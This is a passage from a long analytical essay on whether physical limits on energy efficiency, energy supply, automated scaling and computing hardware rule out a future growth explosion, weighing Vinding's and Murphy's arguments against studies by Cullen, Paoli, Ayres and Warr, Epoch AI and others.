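| Large electric motors | 90% | 100% | 0.15 |
| Best simple silicon solar cell | 27.8% | 33% | 0.25 |
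| Best combined-cycle gas plant | 64% | 84% | 0.4 |
| Best LED bulbs on sale | 210 lm/W | 350 lm/W | 0.7 |
| Best solar cell of any kind, in concentrated light | 47.6% | 86% | 0.9 |
| Average coal power plant (2005) | 34% | 66% | 1.0 |
| Petrol engines in cars | 20% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Heat pumps, at a 10°C difference | 4 | 30 | 2.9 |
| Crops in a typical field | 0.1% | 5% | 5.6 |
| Rock crushing | 1% | 100% | up to 6.6 |

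The table uses different kinds of limits. The 66 percent for coal is the Carnot limit for steam at 600°C, close to the highest temperature that today's boilers can withstand. The figures for cars and LEDs are Paoli and Cullen's technical limits, which are lower than the purely theoretical limits because they include friction, the properties of materials and other losses that no design can avoid. They don't factor in cost. For large industrial motors, for example, the technical limit is about 98 percent, and motors on sale already reach 96.8 percent.

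The largest numbers are also the least certain. The figure for heat pumps overstates what a better machine could achieve on its own, because manufacturers usually measure a coefficient of performance of 4 over a wider temperature gap than the figure assumes. A common test takes heat from air at 7°C and delivers water at 35°C. The limit for that task is 11, which leaves room for about 1.5 doublings of efficiency. Cullen compares a typical coefficient of 3 with an ideal of about 10, which gives 1.7 doublings. The rest of the gain would require radiators large enough to heat a room while hardly warmer than its air.

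In 2008 the plant scientists Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated that photosynthesis could turn at most 4.6 percent of sunlight into plant matter in crops such as wheat, and 6 percent in crops such as maize. People can't eat the whole plant, and many fields lie bare for part of the year, so the practical room for improvement in food production is less than 5.6 doublings. That room is still large, and larger for meat, because animals turn only about a tenth of their feed into food.

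The 1 percent figure for rock counts only the energy that ends up in the newly exposed surfaces. No known method breaks rock without also bending and heating it, so nobody expects a mill to come near 100 percent. Engineers find much higher efficiencies when they compare mills with the most energy-efficient method they know, which is slowly crushing single pieces of rock.

### Murphy's list and Vinding's range

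Vinding claims that most machines and energy technologies already operate at 15 to 40 percent of the physical limit. He infers that engineers can't double their efficiency more than a couple of times, if that. Reaching the limit would take about 1.3 doublings from 40 percent and 2.7 from 15 percent, so his conclusion roughly follows.

It is less clear that Vinding's range describes most machines. It closely matches the heat-engine efficiencies in Murphy's 2011 post: 15 to 25 percent for cars and 30 to 40 percent for power plants. But those figures are shares of the energy in the fuel, not of the maximum possible efficiency. If Vinding's range has the same origin, the machines are closer to their limit than he says. With a Carnot limit of 80 percent, heat engines would have 1 to 2.4 doublings of efficiency left.

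Vinding also quotes a list from the same post, in which Murphy names electric motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric power and electricity transmission as technologies that work at near-perfect efficiency, often around 90 percent. A reader of Vinding's essay replied that the list was cherry-picked and that most technologies are far from fundamental limits. The reader's examples were heat pumps, crops and rock crushing, which are the last three rows of the table. Vinding answered that he had meant Murphy's list as examples, not as a representative sample.

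Both sets of examples are selective. The devices on Murphy's list mostly handle electricity or moving water, high-grade forms of energy that machines can convert almost completely. The reader chose tasks where people use high-grade energy to do something crude, or where a plant converts the energy. Either list could be extended without settling the dispute, which depends on how much energy goes through each kind of device.

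In Do the Math, Murphy noted that furnaces and water heaters used about 10 percent of American energy. Replacing them with perfect heat pumps would cut that energy use tenfold but total energy use by only 9 percent, equivalent to about 0.14 doublings of overall efficiency. About two thirds of American energy went through heat engines, which he thought could improve by little more than a factor of two. Allowing for some gains elsewhere, he estimated that the whole economy could roughly double its efficiency, though he accepted that others might prefer a factor of three or four.

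### The efficiency of the world's energy use

Cullen and Allwood (2010), in *Theoretical efficiency limits in energy conversion devices*, estimated that global energy conversion is only 11 percent efficient and that perfect devices would reduce energy demand by almost 90 percent. Efficiency could therefore double at most 3.2 times, which is more than the top of Vinding's range.

Their result depends on measuring the quality of energy as well as its quantity. A gas boiler that turns all its fuel into warm water loses no energy, but it wastes most of the fuel's ability to do work, which engineers call exergy. When the air outside is freezing, at most 15 percent of the energy in heat at 50°C could be turned into work, according to the Carnot formula. A boiler that is almost 100 percent efficient by the usual measure can therefore be only 15 percent efficient in terms of exergy.

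In his 2009 thesis, Cullen calculates each device's overall efficiency by multiplying its ordinary efficiency by a factor for the quality of its output, then by the efficiency of every earlier step in supplying its energy. Gas burners, for example, turn an average of 64 percent of their fuel's energy into useful heat. Multiplying by a quality factor of 21 percent gives 13 percent, and losses in supplying the gas reduce this to 12 percent. Other results for 2005 were 25 percent for aircraft engines, 20 percent for diesel engines, 17 percent for electric motors, 7 percent for electric heaters and 2 percent for refrigeration and air conditioning. The figure for electric motors is low because power plants lose two thirds of their fuel's energy before the electricity reaches the motors.

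We can test Vinding's range against these figures. Devices that reach at least 15 percent on Cullen's measure use about 165 of the 475 exajoules (10^18 joules each) that the world uses a year, or roughly a third. No group of devices reaches 40 percent. By this standard, the reader was right that most energy use is far from fundamental limits.

However, this standard is very demanding, and Cullen says the theoretical limits may not be achievable in practice. Paoli and Cullen later applied their technical limits to Britain's energy use in 2013. Devices there converted 69 percent of the energy delivered to users into useful forms, and at the technical limits they would convert 88 percent. Energy demand would fall by a quarter, which is equivalent to only about 0.4 doublings of efficiency. By this standard, Vinding's claim overstated how much room for improvement remains.

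The two results differ so much mainly because the British study leaves out losses at power stations and measures the quantity of energy, not its quality. It also assumes that the types of device stay the same, so it counts the savings from a more efficient boiler but not from replacing the boiler with a heat pump. Existing types of device are close to their limit, but other ways of providing the same heat could in principle use much less energy.

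Replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a power plant converts 60 percent of its gas into electricity, the grid loses 7 percent of that, and the heat pump delivers four units of heat per unit of electricity. Each unit of gas then provides 2.2 units of heat, against 0.93 from a good boiler. The plant is much less efficient than the boiler in the usual sense, but together the plant and heat pump can heat a house with less than half the gas. With Cullen's average figures of 40 percent for gas plants and 3 for heat pumps, they provide only about a fifth more heat than the boiler from the same gas.

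Poor use of high-quality energy is also the largest source of loss in Cullen's accounts. Over 40 percent of the world's losses occur when heat flows from something hot to something cooler, as when a flame at over 1,000°C warms bath water. Combustion itself accounts for another 30 percent. Friction accounts for only about 5 percent, so better lubricants and bearings would save little energy.

Theoretical limits do not seem to explain why global energy efficiency has risen so slowly. Cullen estimates it at 11 percent for 2005, compared with an earlier estimate of 10 percent for 1990. That is a gain of about 0.6 percent a year, while nearly 90 percent of the theoretical potential remained. Possible reasons for the slow rise are that old equipment lasts for decades, energy is often cheap, and the remaining improvements can be hard to engineer.

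In Britain, switching to the best devices already on the market would have saved 16 percent of the energy, nearly two thirds of what perfect engineering could save. Some fields may also have received too little attention. In his doctoral thesis, Paoli counted patents and found little innovation in heat pumps and air coolers compared with the energy they could save.

### Efficient devices in wasteful systems

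A device can be close to its efficiency limit while the system around it wastes most of the energy it delivers. Cullen separates conversion devices, such as boilers and engines, which turn energy into another useful form, from what he calls passive systems, such as houses and car bodies. A passive system holds heat or motion for a while, giving people a warm room or a journey, and loses it as low-grade heat.

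Suppose an uninsulated house needs 20,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year and has a boiler that is 93 percent efficient. The boiler burns about 21,500 kilowatt-hours of gas. A perfect boiler would save 1,500 kilowatt-hours, or 7 percent. Insulation that cut the heat loss by 60 percent would save almost 13,000, even with the old boiler. The boiler's efficiency can rise by only a tenth of a doubling, which is much less than the improvement still possible in the house.

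Many of these services also have no fixed minimum energy requirement. A perfectly insulated house would need no heating, and a car on a level road needs energy only to overcome drag and friction and to replace what it loses in braking. Cullen therefore used engineering models of buildings, factories and vehicles to estimate practical limits, and found that better passive systems could save 73 percent of the energy. The largest savings came from insulating buildings and making vehicles lighter.

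Motors are the first item on Murphy's list. Cullen gives their typical efficiency as 95 percent, which leaves room for less than a tenth of a doubling. But an American government study found that the whole motor-driven system, including the pump or compressor, is only 45 percent efficient, which leaves room for more than one doubling.

The opposite mistake, crediting an efficient device with savings that are lost elsewhere in the system, is just as easy to make. Do the Math compares a petrol car that uses 20 percent of its fuel energy with an electric car that uses 70 percent of the electricity it draws. By that measure, the electric car is 3.5 times as efficient. But if its electricity comes from a fossil-fuel plant that is 40 percent efficient, over a grid that is 90 percent efficient, its overall efficiency is about 25 percent. With the best gas plants, it would be about 40 percent, twice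 that of the petrol car.

### What the headroom is worth in growth

Gains in devices and in passive systems multiply. If devices reached Paoli and Cullen's technical limits and passive systems reached Cullen's practical ones, the same services would need about a fifth of the energy (0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20), which is 2.3 doublings of efficiency. With perfect devices, the total would be about five doublings. Both estimates are rough, and the lower one applies a British figure to the whole world. It also leaves out power plants and the switch to heat pumps, so the practical headroom is probably somewhat above 2.3 doublings. Vinding's "couple" of doublings is therefore a reasonable estimate for the economy as a whole, though his range describes individual machines poorly.

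Efficiency has contributed to growth but has not been its main source. In Murphy's data, world energy use grew by about 2 percent a year while the energy needed per dollar of output fell by about 1 percent a year, so output grew by about 3 percent a year. Part of that 1 percent came from spending on services, not from better machines. If machines stopped becoming more efficient and nothing else changed, growth would therefore fall by less than a third.

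A doubling of efficiency is also worth less than a doubling of output. When lamps or boilers become more efficient, people use somewhat more light and heat, but Paoli and Cullen cite evidence that in rich countries this extra use usually cancels less than 30 percent of the expected energy savings. People spend the money they save on other things, which have their own limits.

Even if each doubling of efficiency doubled output, the remaining efficiency gains would run out quickly in a growth explosion. At 3 percent growth a year, 2.3 doublings would last about 54 years and five doublings about 120. At 30 percent, they would last 6 and 13 years. After that, growth would have to come from more machines and more energy, or from activities such as computing, where the energy needed per operation can still fall a long way.

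## Whether growth can continue by adding energy and machines

Even if engines and motors never became more efficient, people could raise output by building more of them and supplying them with more energy. Vinding doubts that this could happen much faster than in the past, because expansion costs more when machines stop improving. Others expect AI to end the shortage of people to build and run the machines, which has been the main limit on expansion so far.

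### Useful work and output

The usual models explain growth by capital, labour and a residual for technology, and leave out energy. Ayres and Warr (2005), in *Accounting for growth*, added it as a third input for the United States since 1900. With raw energy as the input, they still needed the residual to explain most of the growth. They then replaced raw energy with useful work, the motion and heat that animals, engines and furnaces deliver:

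useful work = energy supplied × efficiency of conversion

With useful work as an input, the model reproduced American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s with almost no residual. If the model is right, much of what economists call technological progress was a rise in the efficiency of converting energy into useful work. Once that efficiency reaches its limit, useful work can keep growing at its old rate only if the energy supply expands faster.

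*Exergy economics* calls this the core claim of a line of research, and one that orthodox economics does not recognise. It also lists the shift to higher-quality forms of energy as a source of useful work, alongside more energy and better conversion. That shift can still go further. Electricity makes up about 23 percent of the energy that final users consume, and Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026* reports an estimate that 33 percent would already be economical with existing technology.

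Vinding makes a similar argument for the whole world. Growth in energy use has closely followed growth in output, and both have slowed in recent decades. He infers that output is unlikely to explode unless energy production does too.

But the correlation doesn't show whether energy use drives growth or growth drives energy use. In the conventional view, people who become richer for other reasons buy more energy. *Exergy, power and work in the US economy, 1900–1998* (Ayres, Warr and Ayres, 2003) rejects this view and describes a loop in which cheaper inputs lower prices, demand rises, and larger-scale production lowers costs again. Coal and steam power drove the most important such loop of the first industrial revolution. If growth works like this, energy use is both a cause and a consequence of growth, and the correlation can't show how much of each.

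The good fit is also less impressive than it looks, because many things rose steadily in twentieth-century America, including years of schooling, and several of them could probably have replaced the residual. The model is least reliable for the decades of the slowdown, since its fit became somewhat worse after the mid-1970s. Ayres and Warr suggest that it may need information technology as a fourth input.

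Economists also object that energy usually accounts for less than a tenth of an economy's costs. In standard theory, an input's share of costs indicates how much output depends on it, so 10 percent more energy should raise output by less than 1 percent. Supporters of Ayres and Warr reply that cost share is a poor guide to the importance of something that nothing else can replace. They have a point about large cuts, since a factory without electricity produces nothing, but it is less clear that their argument applies to a factory that already has all the electricity it needs.

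### Energy intensity up to 2026

Energy intensity is total energy supply divided by gross domestic product (GDP). If it falls by 2 percent in a year when GDP grows by 3 percent, energy use rises by about 1 percent. According to the International Energy Agency's *State of Energy Policy 2026*, the world now uses about 30 percent less energy per unit of output than in 2000. That is an improvement of about 1.4 percent a year.

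The pace has varied. The figures below come from ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency* for 1990–2010, Power Technology for the next two periods, the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) for 2024, and Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026) for the last two years.

| Period | Yearly fall in energy intensity |
|---|---|
| 1990–2010 | 1.2% |
| 2010–2019 | about 2% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.3% |
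| 2024 | about 1% |
| 2025 | just over 2% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 3% |

The improvement in 2026 followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil from the Gulf, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Yet PressAfrik's *IA, climatisation et véhicules électriques* reports that the IEA expected GDP to grow by about 3 percent for the year, with no growth in energy demand. Output can therefore grow at its usual rate for a year without more energy, which counts against a rigid link between the two. But Rinnovabili notes that some households and firms used less because fuel was scarce or expensive. That part of the gain didn't come from efficiency, and they can't keep cutting back every year.

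A growth explosion would need far more energy unless energy intensity fell much faster than it ever has. If output grew by 30 percent a year and intensity fell by 3 percent, energy use would grow by 26 percent a year and double every three years. To limit growth in energy use to 5 percent a year, intensity would have to fall by 19 percent a year, more than six times as fast as in 2026.

Output might become less material as it grew. After 25 years of 30 percent annual growth, it would be about 700 times as large, and people would not want 700 times as many houses. A forum comment in *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* suggests that they would instead buy ever more elaborate hospitals and medical equipment. Design and coordination might then limit growth more than the supply of materials and energy. This is plausible for the later stages of a growth explosion, but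 the early stages would probably require a great deal of construction, including new chip factories and power plants.

### The exchange on scaling

Vinding grants that growth by scaling alone may be possible in theory, but he expects it to become too expensive. A more efficient machine produces more output for the same money, and its owner can invest part of the gain. When efficiency stops rising, each further expansion costs more than people are used to, and the funds available for investment grow more slowly.

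A commenter on Vinding's essay accepted that falling growth rates are significant evidence for his view but thought that limits on hardware efficiency hardly mattered. The commenter had in mind an explosion in the amount of hardware, with many more mines and chip factories, together with rapid improvement in software. Vinding answered that such an expansion seemed even less likely without large efficiency gains.

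The commenter then argued that human labor is limited, because training a new worker takes about 20 years, a person works about eight hours a day, and nobody can invest in creating more people and expect a return. Robots that matched human performance would have none of these limits. If a factory could produce a skilled robot in days, that would itself be a massive gain in efficiency.

This answers much of the cost argument. Thermodynamics limits how efficient a motor or an engine can be, but it sets no comparable limit on how quickly an economy can add skilled workers, and the present way of adding them is very slow.

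Vinding's other argument started from the number of robots in use, which was growing by roughly 12 percent a year. If robots eventually do most of the work but output per robot doesn't rise, he reasoned, the economy can't grow by more than 12 percent a year either. Even so, he added, after 20 years of such growth, factories would make more robots in a single year than had been made in all of history before those 20 years began. Growth has been slower more recently. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before.

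The commenter replied that past growth rates are misleading once a better technology overtakes an older one. General-purpose robots are still mostly a research project. Estimating their future growth from today's robots is like using the number of fusion plants being built now to estimate how many people will build once fusion is the cheapest source of energy. In 1975, asking when personal computers would overtake other office equipment would have been a better way to predict their spread than extrapolating their sales.

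Vinding objected that fusion plants become competitive more or less all at once because they produce only energy, while robots take over work task by task. He therefore expected the number of robots to keep rising at familiar rates.

Today's industrial robots mostly repeat programmed movements in workplaces built around them. Their growth rate reflects how much work of that kind there is, so it is weak evidence of how much demand there would be for a robot that could do a plumber's job. Vinding may well be right that the change will be gradual, but gradual change can still be fast. If robots took over another 1 percent of all physical tasks every month, they would be doing all of them in just over eight years.

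The commenter also conceded that faster scaling would raise some growth rates but would not be enough for a growth explosion, which would also need a stream of innovations, mainly in software.

### How quickly automated industry could double

Economists have long known that if the number of workers stays the same, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. If capital contributes three eighths of output, as in the American figures for 2025, doubling all machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about 30 percent. But if machines also did the workers' jobs, doubling them would double output, provided that the supply of energy and materials doubled too.

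The growth rate would then depend on how much of their output people reinvested and how quickly new capital paid for itself:

growth rate = (share of output reinvested ÷ value of capital in years of output) − yearly wear

Suppose that, roughly as in today's world economy, capital is worth three years of output, people reinvest a quarter of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or about 3.3 percent. So if nothing else changed, complete automation would let growth continue at about its present rate without new ideas or more workers, but it would not cause explosive growth.

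To grow by 30 percent a year with the same rates of reinvestment and wear, the economy would have to produce its output with capital worth only about 0.7 years of that output. If people reinvested half of output, the limit would rise to 1.4 years. Automation would provide some of this reduction in capital, because automated factories could run at night, when many now stand idle. Much of today's capital is also houses and roads, which do little to produce more machines, and an economy that concentrated on expansion would build fewer of them.

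Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that fully automated industry, in which robot factories build more robot factories, could replicate itself about once a year using today's physical technology. Forethought also guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If a doubling halved the work needed to build a factory, the next replication would take half as long.

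The one-year estimate is rough because nobody has built a factory that makes all its own parts. A robot factory needs motors, chips, steel and electricity, so the mines, smelters and power plants that supply them would have to double too, and the slowest of these would limit how fast the whole system could grow. Forethought itself expects this process to start later and run more slowly than rapid improvement in AI software. A developer can run many copies of a new AI system as soon as its training ends, while each generation of robots has to build the next one.

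Data centres already show how construction can slow an expansion. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says AI's computing power is growing about fivefold a year, and expects the pace to fall because data centres now take so long to build. Growth in computing power could slow considerably and still be far above 30 percent a year.

### Solar power, batteries and data centres

Some parts of the energy system are already growing almost as fast as the whole economy would in a growth explosion. According to the energy think tank Ember, solar panels generated 29 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023 and provided about 7 percent of the world's electricity. Growth was similar in the first half of 2025. If solar output kept growing at 29 percent a year, it would double in less than three years, and in about a decade it would equal all the electricity the world generated in 2024.

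According to the IEA, demand for electric vehicle batteries grew by about a quarter in 2024. The oil shock has since increased sales further. Infobae reports that drivers in the European Union bought 50 percent more electric cars from January to September 2026 than a year earlier. In China, electricity use for charging such vehicles was also rising by 50 percent.

Data centres' electricity use has grown more slowly than their computing power because chips now do more with each unit of energy. The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use, after growth of around 12 percent a year since 2017. Anews reports that electricity demand has grown twice as fast as total energy demand since 2019, partly because of data centres, air conditioning, industrial motors and electric vehicles. PressAfrik reports that electricity use is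 expected to rise by about 3.6 percent in 2026.

The growth of solar power shows that factories with human workers can keep doubling their output of a complicated product every three years for a long time. That weakens the argument that hardware can't expand quickly. However, a young industry can take workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole can't do. Solar power has also partly replaced other sources of energy instead of adding to them. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article on the agency's latest World Energy Outlook, that renewables should become the world's largest source of energy only in the early 2040s.

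The energy needed to make the panels would not prevent rapid expansion either. A modern panel in a sunny place takes about a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. So if the number of panels grew by 30 percent a year, building new ones would take about 30 percent of the energy the existing ones produced, leaving the rest for other uses.

### Near and distant limits

Energy use can't grow at a steady percentage forever. *The future of growth* (Vinding 2017) quotes a calculation by Tom Murphy, who noted that American energy use had risen by about 2.9 percent a year for some 350 years. Murphy assumed a slower rate of 2.3 percent, which multiplies energy use by ten every century, and calculated when energy use would reach various limits. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach the same limits at 30 percent a year.

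| Energy people would need | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | under 350 | about 30 |
| Solar panels on the whole Earth, oceans included | 400 | 35 |
| All the light of the sun | 1,350 | about 120 |
| All the light of every star in the galaxy | 2,500 | about 220 |

The last row is impossible at either speed, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Nuclear fusion would not help much in the long run. Murphy pointed out that after 1,400 years of growth at 2.3 percent a year, any source of energy would have to produce more power than the sun.

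Heat would become a problem much earlier if the energy came from fusion, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At about 60 times today's energy use, this heat would equal roughly 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. Energy use would reach that level in about 180 years if it grew 2.3 percent a year, and in about 16 years if it grew 30 percent a year.

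Robin Hanson calculated a limit for the economy itself, assuming ten billion people and an economy that doubles every 15 years. After 10,000 years it would be 10^200 times as large, but the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Vinding adds that every atom would have to support one such person after 3,000 years. At 3 percent growth, reaching that point would take about 4,700 years. The limit is less firm than Murphy's, because physics sets no limit on how much people can value an arrangement of atoms, but it is hard to imagine an economy that got around it.

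These ceilings limit how much growth is left, but not how fast it could happen. Energy use could rise about 3,000-fold, or between eleven and twelve doublings, before solar panels covered all land. Those doublings could take three and a half centuries or three decades. Hanson himself expects his much faster growth mode to come first. Vinding accepts that the path to near-zero growth is an open question and that the present decline could be temporary.

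Vinding compares the economy to a human body, which stops growing in the late teens. The comparison supports his conclusion that growth must end, but children's growth slows each year until puberty and then speeds up for a while. Someone who had seen only the first ten years could easily mistake the slowdown for a sign that the child was nearing adult height.

Nor can such a distant ceiling explain the slowdown since the 1960s. In the standard S-shaped curve for growth towards a limit, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the room people have already used:

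growth rate = initial rate × (1 − present size ÷ limit)

Energy use is one three-thousandth of the limit for land, so the limit would so far have lowered a growth rate of 2.3 percent to 2.299 percent. It would cut the rate by a tenth only once energy use was about 300 times as high as today.

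## Whether computing hardware is running out of room

Computer chips have more room to improve than engines or lamps, but by several measures their progress slowed after about 2005. Vinding counts this slowdown among his main reasons to doubt a growth explosion. In 2021 he expected Moore's law to end within a few years. He also doubted that better software would make up for it, because software seemed to improve only as fast as hardware allowed.

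### Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip computes by turning billions of them on and off. For about three decades, each generation of smaller transistors was also faster and used less energy. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly

energy per switch = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

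where capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor stores per volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor to 70 percent and lower the voltage to 70 percent as well. Capacitance also falls to 70 percent, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7³, or 34 percent. The transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, and twice as many fit into the same area. The new chip can then do nearly three times as much work with the same power.

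This depended on lowering the voltage, which became difficult in the early 2000s. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current. To run at a lower voltage, it must also turn on at a lower voltage, and every 60 millivolts taken off that threshold can multiply the leakage by as much as ten. Engineers can't avoid this in an ordinary transistor at room temperature, because it results from the random thermal motion of electrons. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite evidence that leakage grew from about 0.01 percent to about 10 percent of the power used for switching as the features on chips shrank from 1,000 to 100 nanometres.

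Chip makers therefore almost stopped lowering the voltage, which is still about 0.7 volts. At a constant voltage, shrinking a transistor to 70 percent of its size cuts the energy per switch by only 30 percent. If the chip also ran 1.4 times as fast with twice as many transistors, it would use twice the power and overheat.

Chip designers gave up rapid increases in clock speed after 2004. A typical desktop processor ran at about 33 million cycles per second in 1990, and the fastest reached 3.8 billion in 2004. Today's fastest reach about 6 billion in short bursts, and NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, runs at 1.8 billion. Chip makers used the additional transistors to put more processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can be split among them.

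A physical limit on how one kind of switch turns off caused this slowdown. Engineers later reduced the leakage by orders of magnitude with transistors whose gate surrounds the current on three sides. Forecasts from the early 2000s that leakage would soon use most of a chip's power were wrong, though voltages did not resume their old decline.

### Koomey's law and the TOP500

Koomey's law describes how many computations a computer can do per joule of energy. Ho and colleagues report that this number doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Annual growth therefore fell from 59 to 29 percent.

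Growth in supercomputer speed slowed a little later. The TOP500 list ranks the fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of equations. The leading machine's speed rose from about 60 billion operations per second in 1993 to 34 petaflops, or 34 million billion operations per second, in 2013, an increase of 94 percent a year. The leader in June 2026, a Chinese machine called LineShine, ran at 2,198 petaflops (TOP500 2026), 65 times the 2013 speed. At the earlier growth rate, it would have been about 5,500 times as fast as the 2013 leader.

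Growth in the list's record dropped and then held steady, as growth in world output did. The list does not show the gradual slowdown that Vinding expects as a technology nears its limit. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) gives the record as 442 petaflops in June 2021, which means it grew by 38 percent a year both from 2013 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2026.

The list has also become a poor guide to the most powerful computers. Its benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, while AI systems mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. AI companies also seldom submit their machines. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 million petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if one counts a 64-bit operation as sixteen 16-bit ones, Colossus 2 has roughly 40 times the capacity of LineShine.

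### AI chips per dollar and per watt

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to the data-centre chips NVIDIA released from 2007 to 2025. Most AI systems run on such chips.

| NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% |
| Launch price | 15% |
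| Power use | 5% |
| 16-bit operations per watt | 55% |
| 16-bit operations per dollar | 41% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. It has grown much more slowly than computing speed, so programs that need a lot of data gain less from a new chip than its advertised speed implies.

The 16-bit speed of each year's best AI chip grew by 69 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this is only slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling together brought their fastest gains. But the best AI chips also became 23 percent more expensive each year, which offsets a good part of the gain for buyers.

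Some of the progress came from steps that can't be repeated many times. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and, a year later, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together these made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Halving the number of bits cuts the circuitry needed for a simple multiplier to about a quarter, but the newest chips already use 4-bit numbers, which leaves at most two more halvings. Designers have also taken resources away from other uses. NVIDIA's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 and has fallen since, which matters to scientists who simulate the climate or chemical reactions.

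Shrinking transistors now does little to improve chips. The names of manufacturing processes no longer describe any real dimension. On a "3-nanometre" chip, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart, and according to an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, this distance will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, against 80 billion in the H100, but it consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, each with only 30 percent more transistors than the H100. So Vinding was largely right about transistor shrinking, but it matters less than he thought because chips have improved in other ways.

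Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusting for inflation and for the number of bits used to represent each number. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. It hardly grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

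Prices also depend on competition. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, partly because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturers, whereas NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin. A price war could therefore raise performance per dollar without any technical progress, and a monopoly's high prices could obscure progress.

The longer record doesn't look like a steady approach to a ceiling either. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that computing power per dollar had doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s but only every three to five years in the 2010s. NVIDIA's new chip in 2020 offered just 5 percent more 32-bit computation per dollar than its 2017 chip. In 2021 there was good reason to think that progress was running out. At the recent rate of 49 percent a year, however, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, which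 is faster than the long-run average, though the recent figure counts speed on lower-precision numbers and the older ones mostly do not.

Energy efficiency has also kept improving. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the best AI chips double their computations per joule about every two years. This is slower than the 55 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, probably in part because they count the switch to specialised circuits as progress. Both rates exceed the 29 percent a year that Koomey's law gives for computers since 2000.

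### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always produces heat. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves it at 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the entropy of the bit. Since total entropy can't fall, the surroundings must take up at least as much, and they do so as heat:

minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

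Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, about 250 million times the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Engineers can't close most of this gap, because a multiplication takes many switches and each has to work reliably. Ho and colleagues estimated how much of it they could close in ordinary silicon chips.

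A reliable switch needs ten to several hundred times as much energy as Landauer's minimum, because at the minimum random thermal motion would constantly flip bits. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in any one operation. Including the circuits that control it could raise that number many times over.

Moving data through the wires between transistors takes more energy than the arithmetic itself. The arithmetic in a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), but sending one bit across a chip takes about 600, and fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5,000. The charge a wire needs per centimetre has hardly changed in 15 years, so the remaining ways to save energy are shorter wires and lower voltages. Ho and colleagues think practical chips couldn't go below 0.1 volts.

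They drew random values from the plausible range for each of these quantities and combined them. The central estimate is a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Since a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one, that is roughly 207 times the efficiency of an H100, or 7.7 doublings. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so efficiency can probably double between 5 and 10 more times.

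This is much more than the 2.3 to 5 doublings left in the whole economy's energy use. But a reader of Vinding's essay had thought ordinary computing could become about 100,000 times more efficient, which is far above the plausible range. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a 207-fold improvement would take 16 years from the H100's launch in 2022, so the present kind of chip could reach its limit in the late 2030s.

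Energy efficiency also has little effect on the cost of computing at present. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If the chip were free, computing would be 11 times cheaper. If it were also 207 times more efficient, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grew 49 percent a year, it would take a little over 19 years to improve that much, and further gains would require cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer.

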